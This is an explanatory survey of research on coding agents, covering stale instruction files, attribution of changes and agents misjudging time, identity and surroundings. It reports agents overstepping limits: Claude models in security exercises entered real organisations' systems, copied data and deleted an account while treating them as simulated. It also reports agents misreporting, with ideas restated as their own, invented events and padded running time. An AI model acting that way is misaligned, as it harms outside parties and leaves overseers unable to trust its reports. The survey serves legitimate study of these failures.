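CONCORD compares the prompt with its source, so it can't help when the source itself is out of date. Many software projects have an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe a case at the software company Supabase. For 13 days after its developers moved a dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, an instruction file still listed version 18.

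To measure the effect of such files, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with `print` while the code used `logging`. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

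Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices and the code in 4.2 per cent. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file that told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4 per cent.

| Result | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
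|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Codex CLI rewrote existing code in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Claude Code almost always noticed that the file conflicted with the code but usually followed the file anyway, so its errors didn't come from failing to read the code.

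According to Xu and Wu, agents can follow outdated instructions over the current code because of how each is presented to the model. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" describes how the code once worked, but it is worded as a command. The harness also delivers the file containing that line as an instruction. Claude Code, for example, puts the file in a user message with a note that the model must follow it exactly. The code arrives only as the output of a file-reading tool, and developers train models to rank tool output below instructions. This training protects agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page or file to control an agent, but it also gives outdated instructions priority over the current code.

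On this account, the added sentence works because it is also given as an instruction. The results fit, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that models obey whichever instruction addresses the situation most directly. A stricter test, which Xu and Wu didn't run, would present the same outdated line once as an instruction and once as tool output.

Their experiment also doesn't show how often instruction files are wrong. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They estimated that 2.2 per cent were real errors. Developers fixed 61 per cent of the references that became outdated when code moved, mostly in the same commit (a recorded set of changes) that moved the code.

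Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less accurate. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules on the day they were written, usually in older code. Many of these rules describe a design that the team wants but hasn't reached. Ghimire and Damian give the example "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it", where `moment` is a code library. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence could see `moment` throughout the existing code and keep using it despite the rule.

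The sentence is therefore safer to apply to descriptions of how a project works than to rules about how it should change. An agent can use the project's history to help tell the two apart. If the code changed after someone wrote the line, as at Supabase, the line may be outdated. If the conflicting code is older than the line, the team may not have finished the change.

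## Can an agent tell the changes it caused from those made by others?

When a file changes during an agent's task, the cause may be the agent, the user, another agent or a program running in the background. An agent that misjudges the cause may undo a colleague's change or leave its own mistake in place. Biologists and psychologists have studied the same problem in animals and people since 1950, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas.

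### Sensing the results of one's own movement

When a person's eyes move, the image on the retina shifts much as it would if the room had moved. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) traces the usual terms for this problem to the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt. Reafference is sensory input caused by an animal's own action, and exafference is input caused by a change in its surroundings. The eye responds to both in the same way, so the nervous system needs further information to tell them apart.

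Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain sends a copy of each movement command, the efference copy, to its sensory areas, which subtract the input the movement should produce from the input that arrives. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* calls the remainder a "residual", which indicates an external cause.

They tested the idea on blowflies. When a fly's surroundings rotate, the fly turns with them, a reflex that steadies its view. This reflex doesn't interfere when the fly turns by itself. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, so that when the fly turned, its view moved in the opposite direction from usual. Once the fly began to turn, it kept circling.

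Subtracting the expected shift in view from the observed one explains the circling. Suppose a turn normally shifts the view by 10 degrees. The residual is then 10 − 10 = 0. With the head rotated, it is −10 − 10 = −20, the same signal that a large movement of the surroundings would produce, so the fly turns to follow it. If the brain simply switched the reflex off during voluntary movement, the reversed view would have had no effect.

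### How people judge what they caused

The comparator model applies this mechanism to the sense of agency, the human experience of causing an effect. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) explains that the brain predicts the sensory result of a movement command and compares that prediction with what happens. The person registers the event as self-caused if the two match and as externally caused if they don't.

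The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people mainly infer whether they caused an action, both during and after it. In his account, the feeling of having caused an action is strongest when a person thought of it beforehand, the action matched the thought and nothing else could have caused it. In one of his experiments, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When they heard an instruction before each movement, they felt considerable control over the hands. They had sent no movement command, so they probably had no efference copy to compare with what they saw.

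Synofzik and colleagues argue that neither account is enough. Inference after the event would be too slow to keep a person's view steady, and even crickets, which probably can't reason with concepts, distinguish input they produce from input with an outside cause. The researchers therefore divide the sense of agency into two steps. In the first, the feeling of agency, a person automatically registers having acted. In the second, the judgement of agency, the person forms a belief about who acted, drawing also on background knowledge, such as knowing that no one else is in the room. At each step, the brain gives more weight to the more reliable cues.

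Recent experiments challenge the comparator model more directly. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) asked people to hit a target on a screen by moving a pen hidden under a cover. The computer sometimes reported a hit as a miss, or a near miss as a hit. Participants rated their control over the result from 0 to 100. Ratings were high when the computer reported a hit, whether or not the participant had actually hit the target. The comparator model instead predicts high ratings whenever the report matches the movement, even for a true miss. But participants couldn't see the pen, so their predictions may have been too vague for a false report to contradict. A second experiment that allowed larger errors had the same overall result, though each experiment had only 16 participants.

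Schreiner and colleagues also cite research in which people accepted responsibility for typing errors that someone else had secretly inserted. These typists felt that they had made the errors, but their attribution was wrong. The evidence on AI agents concerns only attribution, the ability to match a change to its cause. A simple program with an accurate log can do this without experiencing anything.

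### Agency gain

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, turns the comparison into a number. Two models predict the next observation, and only one of them receives the system's own action as an input. Then

agency gain = (error of the prediction that ignores the action)² − (error of the prediction that includes it)².

Suppose an agent adds one line to a 40-line file and, on reading it again, finds 44 lines.

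| Prediction | Expected lines | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent's edit | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Includes the agent's edit | 41 | 3 | 9 |

The agency gain is 16 − 9 = 7. Three lines remain unexplained, and they correspond to the residual in the theory of reafference.

The gain of 7 is not a count of anything in the file. If the agent adds *a* lines and everyone else adds *w*, then

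agency gain = (*a* + *w*)² − *w*² = *a*² + 2*aw*.

Here *a* = 1 and *w* = 3, so the gain is 1 + 6 = 7, and most of it comes from the second term, which includes other people's lines. If a colleague had deleted one line instead, *w* would be −1 and the gain would be 1 − 2 = −1, even though the agent's edit had worked. Over many steps, the second term averages to about zero if other changes are unrelated to the agent's and add lines as often as they remove them, so the average gain is more informative than the gain from any single step.

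A line count also can't show who added which lines. The file would have 44 lines if the agent's edit had failed and a colleague had added four. To rule this out, the agent has to compare the lines themselves.

### What small networks learned

Ye measured agency gain in a neural network with fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers (a large language model has billions). The network carried an internal state from step to step and predicted four fluctuating signals, and its own action changed one of them. In five training runs, using information about the action reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 84 per cent.

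This result depended on the network trying several candidate actions at each step and taking the one on which the two predictions differed most. When Ye trained the network to increase agency gain directly, it settled on an almost constant action and the advantage disappeared. The prediction that ignores the action can also learn a constant effect. Similarly, if an agent added exactly one line at every step, a model without access to its actions could learn to expect one more line each time.

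Ye also tested whether the network's internal state showed that it had just acted. A simple classifier reading that state detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments shortly after an action. The figure rose to 56.5 per cent when the network received a fading trace of its recent actions as an extra input. The network could therefore use its action to make a prediction without keeping a record of the action that the classifier could reliably detect.

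The network was even worse at recognising another agent's actions. In a version where a second agent affected the same signal, it detected fewer than 3 per cent of the moments after that agent had acted. Most of these results come from one training run each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

An agent can also detect its effects without learning from them. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's comparison in a small simulated agent and tested two main versions with almost identical agency gain, 0.825 and 0.828. Both avoided a harmful action while they had a memory of earlier episodes. After Han cleared that memory, one version always avoided the action and the other never did. Only the first had a mechanism for turning experience of its own effects into lasting changes, so the difference follows largely from the design. The result still shows that a high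 agency gain does not guarantee better behaviour later.

A system can also combine its predictions with evidence that arrives afterwards, as Synofzik and colleagues suggest people do. Kahl and Kopp (2018) built a simulation of handwriting movements on this principle in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*. They report that it correctly identified its own movements from visual feedback.

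### What a language-model agent can compare

A language-model agent has a rough counterpart to an efference copy, because the harness normally keeps each of the model's requests in the prompt. If the prompt contains a request to add one line and the file has gained four, the model has enough information to work out that something else changed the file. But the agent may still mistake a change it caused for someone else's. Compaction can remove the request, a subagent's commands never enter the main agent's prompt, and a background program may change a file many steps after the agent started it.

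A direct test would have an agent and another program change the same files, then compare the agent's account of which changes it made with a full record. Few, if any, published experiments have done this with language-model agents. Experiments on concurrent edits measured whether each edit survived, and ANTE trains agents to forecast test results, but neither tests whether agents can tell who caused a change. The closest evidence is about who produced particular words, ideas or faults.

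### Words placed in a model's mouth

In the 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models would disown words they had not chosen. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test while changing the model's internal calculations. Researchers can often find a pattern of numbers that corresponds to a concept and add it to those calculations. When he added the pattern for "bread" at a point before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect.

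The conversation was the same with and without the added pattern, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier calculations as well as the text. This resembles comparing an outcome with a prior intention. The effect was not reliable, though, and varied between models.

The inserted words were also out of place. A model would probably find it harder to disown a word or tool request that it might well have written. The method can't work for a colleague's edit to a file, because the model made no calculations about that edit when it happened. To identify such an edit, the model has to compare the file with its record of what it did.

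### Users' advice restated as the agent's own idea

An agent can also lose track of where an idea came from. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong user suggestion to each. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, this lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 77.2 to 68.8 per cent.

The researchers then examined how agents wrote about the suggestions. A language model extracted every statement that credited an idea to someone, such as "I think" or "the user suggested", and judged whether the idea was the user's wrong suggestion. In one task, the user blamed a fault on the way a login form cleaned up usernames. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote that it had "initially" thought this was the cause, without mentioning the user.

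An agent might come up with the same wrong idea unprompted, so Wu and colleagues also examined runs of the same tasks without the suggestion. In both models they compared, agents presented the idea as their own more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

Wording may explain part of this increase. Each suggestion had to start with "I think", and a model can copy that phrase along with the advice. "I thought" can also mean "I agreed". The researchers analysed what agents wrote during their work but did not ask them who had proposed the idea, so the agents might have answered correctly if asked.

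Even so, the habit can mislead people who read an agent's notes. If the user suggests a cause and the agent later writes that it suspects the same cause, a reader may mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

### Do agents excuse themselves?

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) describes an experiment that at first seemed to show that agents protect their own side. It simulated a supply chain of six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop, with one agent at each step. The six steps belonged to one, three or six companies. Software inserted a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Each agent read the paperwork that had reached it and, if it noticed a fault, could name the step where it began.

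| Model and number of companies | Correct when the fault began in the agent's own company | Correct when it began in another company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, three | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, six | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six | 18.5% | 63.8% |

Agents were much worse at tracing faults to their own company. But with six companies, a fault in the agent's own company always began at the agent's own step. Because that agent found the fault in paperwork it had just received, it naturally placed the fault earlier in the chain. Whether the fault was in the agent's own company therefore varied with how far the agent was from it.

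Arslan separated the two by looking at chains in which a single company owned every step, so that no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent, depending on where in the chain the fault had begun. The same positions gave nearly the same results when there were three companies:

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
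|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 97.7% | 5.4% | 16.4% |
| Three companies | 97.6% | 1.6% | 17.3% |

The apparent self-excusing was thus an effect of position, partly because GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step in 95 per cent of the cases where a record was missing. It was therefore right mainly when the fault had begun there.

The software inserted these faults and never passed one agent's output to the next, so the agents had not caused any of them. The experiment tested how agents assign blame to a role they have been given, not whether they recognise their own actions. It is still useful for designing a direct test, because an agent that claimed every recent change would score well if its own edits were always the latest.

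### Where the agent ends

Attribution also depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose the harness runs a formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, after every edit. It splits the agent's one long line into three, and a colleague then adds another line. The 40-line file now has 44 lines, but the number that the agent added depends on where an observer draws the boundary:

| What counts as the agent | Lines the agent added | Lines from elsewhere | Agency gain |
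|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 3 | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| The model and its harness | 3 | 1 | 16 − 1 = 15 |

The second row shows the gain if the prediction includes the formatter's changes. The gain more than doubles, although the file is the same in both rows.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem is general. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They say an observer can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions only after making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing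 with it.

The source of an action depends on a similar choice. Abel and colleagues cite research on causal models, which are diagrams of how factors influence one another. Whether a researcher identifies an agent in such a model can depend on which factors the researcher includes. If a diagram of the file contains only the edit request and the final text, it shows the request as the cause of all three lines. If it also contains the formatter's setting, it shows that two of the lines required both the request and the setting.

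The paper offers a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. It describes the choice of frame as arbitrary but mentions that one could choose by usefulness, which often settles practical cases. A developer who wants to know why the model expected 41 lines should draw the boundary around the model, because the formatter was outside its control and may not have been mentioned in its prompt. A colleague reviewing everything that resulted from the agent's edit should include the harness within the boundary. The harness can remove much of the difficulty for the agent by reporting the formatter's changes in its reply to the edit.

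### What logs can settle

A harness can save a copy of the file at each stage and compare them:

| Moment | Lines in the file | What the change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40 | |
| After the agent's edit | 41 | The editing tool added one line |
| After the formatter | 43 | The formatter split that line into three |
| At the agent's next reading | 44 | Something else added one line |

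If nothing else could write to the file during the first three stages, these copies show what the editing tool and the formatter did. The last copy shows only that another line appeared. An operating system can record which program wrote to a file and under which account, but if the agent and the user share an account, the account name won't tell them apart. Git similarly takes an author's name from its settings, so an agent's changes may carry the user's name. A list of the model's tool calls also leaves out files that a background program changed later, unless the log records that the agent started the program.

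Such records can show which program wrote each line and when, but not whether the formatter's two lines belong to the agent, because that depends on whether the formatter counts as part of the agent.

An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. In a second part of the supply-chain study, Arslan asked another language model to find the step where each fault had begun, using either the agents' reports or the original paperwork. In the cases where no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had named the correct step, the other model found it 4.1 per cent of the time from the reports and 60.3 per cent from the paperwork.

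Much of this gap came from one line in each report, which stated where the agent thought the fault began. When Arslan deleted only that line, accuracy in these cases rose from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent. But when at least one agent had named the true step, deleting the line lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. The agents' correct conclusions helped the investigating model, but it often failed to reject incorrect ones.

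GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did better without the line when the agents were wrong. In a simulated software-delivery chain, deleting it raised accuracy by 47.7 points in those cases and made no clear difference when the agents were right. An investigator trying to find out who changed a file should therefore look at the saved copies and the tool log before reading the agent's account.

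## How do agents come to mistake where they are and what they are?

An agent may need to know today's date, how long it has been working, where its commands run, whether it has a body and whether the systems it reaches are real. Often no channel reports these facts, so the model has to infer them from the prompt and from patterns in its training data.

| Fact | Evidence the prompt may contain | What the model may fall back on |
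|---|---|---|
| Date | A line with the date, timestamps in tool results | The last year or so of its training data |
| Elapsed time | Timestamps, the reply from a clock | How long people take over similar tasks |
| Location | The current folder, street or network addresses | How such projects and companies are usually arranged |
| Body | The list of tools, a robot's joint readings | Text by and about people, who have bodies |
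| Reality of the surroundings | The developer's description, the content of replies | Training tasks, many of them simulated |

The evidence for these fallbacks is strongest for the date and elapsed time. Location is often easy to check. For example, a coding agent that is wrong about which folder its shell is in can quickly correct itself by running a command that prints the current folder. But no standard command shows which machines on a network are part of the agent's task and which belong to other people.

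### The date

A model's training data ends at a cutoff, and people go on using the model for months or years afterwards. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues tested which year models assume it is. One test asked directly. The other used verb tense. Given "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given a year in the future, with "will". The implied current year is the first year *y* for which

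*p*(past tense | *y*) < *p*(present or future tense | *y*).

Thirteen models not trained to follow instructions assumed a current year that was, on average, 0.85 years from their training cutoff. Such models answered less consistently when asked for the year directly. Two OLMo2 models, whose data ended in 2023, gave different years depending on how the question was worded. After instruction training, both always answered 2023.

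Putting the correct date in the prompt doesn't change everything in a model's output that depends on the date. When van Adrichem and colleagues specified a year in the prompt, the model's stated year changed to match in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by its verbs changed to match in only 1.7 per cent. The tests used short sentences and mostly small open models, so they don't show how often a large agent with the right date in its prompt still reasons from the wrong one.

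### Elapsed time

A model receives tokens with no signal of how long each took to produce. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor and 20 on a home computer. The prompt normally contains nothing that shows which of these the model is running on.

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both tended to give times that a person might need. The other two, both small open models, guessed too low, and their estimates had no clear relation to the actual times. GPT-5 also had to pick the slower task in 11 pairs where the task labelled harder finished first. It was right twice, so it seems to have judged by apparent difficulty.

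Doing a task didn't help GPT-4o much in estimating how long it had taken. It estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. In longer tasks with tools, it claimed "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes.

Newer agents can check a clock, and some keep time well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told three agents to work on 222 tasks for set times, from about a minute to 60 hours. The table's third column gives the typical factor by which an agent missed the requested time. For example, an agent that works for 10 or 40 minutes when asked for 20 misses by a factor of 2.

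| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly worked until the task seemed finished, and followed the requested time more closely on open-ended work, so its poor result doesn't show that it couldn't read a clock. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait out the rest of the requested time.

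A separate test asked the agents how long a finished run had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time information from the record, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. These agents depended heavily on written evidence of time. But agents may make poor decisions even with timestamps. In TicToc, a benchmark the researchers cite, agents that had them still misjudged when to refresh old information.

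### The shopkeeper in a blazer

In spring 2025, an agent claimed to have a body. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped to run it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Its evidence about its own nature came from a few sources:

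| Source | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | "You are a digital agent", with people at Andon Labs available for physical work. They also called it the "owner" and gave it a name and a "home office". |
| Messages | Orders and questions from staff, sent through the chat program Slack, although the agent had been led to expect email |
| Its own notes | Balances, plans and anything else it had written, whether true or false |
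| Cameras or touch sensors | None among the tools that Anthropic lists |

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' address, to sign a contract. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

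Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes then recorded another invented event, a meeting with security. In the meeting, it was supposedly told that it had been modified as a prank to believe it was a person. After telling staff this, it stopped claiming to be a person.

Missing evidence can't fully explain the episode, because the instructions described Claudius as digital and staff contradicted its claims. One possible explanation is that most shop owners in the training data are people, who visit suppliers and wear clothes. Once Claudius had written that it had signed a contract in person, it could also treat that sentence as evidence at later steps. But Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion or why it ended. It lists the misleading description of Slack among several deceptive features of the set-up, but doesn't establish that any of them caused the confusion.

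Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from December, describes many changes to the shop:

- Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model.
- Claudius received customer records, a web browser, reminders and a permanent view of what each item had cost.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before replying to a request.
- A second agent became its chief executive, and a third sold custom merchandise.

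Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes and doubts that the chief executive agent helped. None of the changes specifically addressed the identity confusion. The follow-up reports no second episode of that kind, but the model, tools and instructions had all changed, so it is impossible to say which of them mattered. Claudius still made mistakes about who held which role. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, it announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

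### Real systems taken for an exercise

An agent's mistake about its surroundings can harm people outside them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computer as part of a security exercise. The prompt described the surroundings as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

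In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's system that belonged to the exercise | The model copied user data and deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
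| An internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet, with targets for other competitors | The model entered one outside organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | The model changed an outside system's settings and read one person's personal information |

Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof. The internal model also considered the possibility of a "future-dated" replica. A model that assumes it is still the year of its training cutoff could easily make this mistake, because the correct date would look made up.

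### Missing evidence, ignored evidence or the task regardless

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty set-ups. The models had received a false description, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website was not clear evidence that they were dealing with a real one. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models also misread or disregarded evidence they had. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

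To check how Mythos 5 read the evidence, researchers showed each tool result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in 1 per cent of its steps. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to answer the question and hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access, whereas the original model often didn't discuss the matter.

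The internal model is a fairer test, because it spent a long stretch deliberating about whether the internet was real. It read 31 per cent of the evidence from that stretch as pointing to a real system, compared with 66 per cent for a separate copy. Its replica theory was also hard to disprove, because a perfect copy of the internet would return the same replies as the real one. Under the usual rule for updating beliefs, no reply could therefore count against the theory.

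Better evidence that the systems were real might not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from a point shortly before it committed to its plan and added signs that they were real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of replies, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside its intended surroundings just as often, in about 45 per cent of cases. An explicit statement that a host was on the public internet did stop the original plan, although the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

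Mythos 5 seems to have kept going because of its own recent actions. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but 40 per cent of the time when there were three steps in between. Both results support the view that Mythos 5 was pursuing the task with little regard for whether its surroundings were real.

Opus 4.7 was roughly right about where it was, but it made a different mistake by assuming, without checking, that it had permission to test the company. When researchers interrupted it with questions, it usually said that the company was real and that it had permission. Further signs that the company was real made little difference to its behaviour. A notice denying permission reduced the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer instruction reduced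 the share to zero.

The lack of a way to stop may have mattered for the other two models. The internal model's target had shut down, so it couldn't complete its task. When researchers gave it a command for ending such a task without penalty, it gave up within four steps of discovering the shutdown in every replay. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point.

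These findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models. The company edited old records to create the replays and relied heavily on language models to classify the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

Training may explain why two of the models concluded that they were in a simulation. Many training tasks take place on imitation websites, where "this is simulated" is the right answer, and Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards that answer whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the situation was simulated. Anthropic found no single cause, but a version of the model trained on more tasks designed to teach it to respect limits showed less biased reasoning.

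Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. This complicates tests of newer models. In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after describing their surroundings, this time correctly, as simulated.
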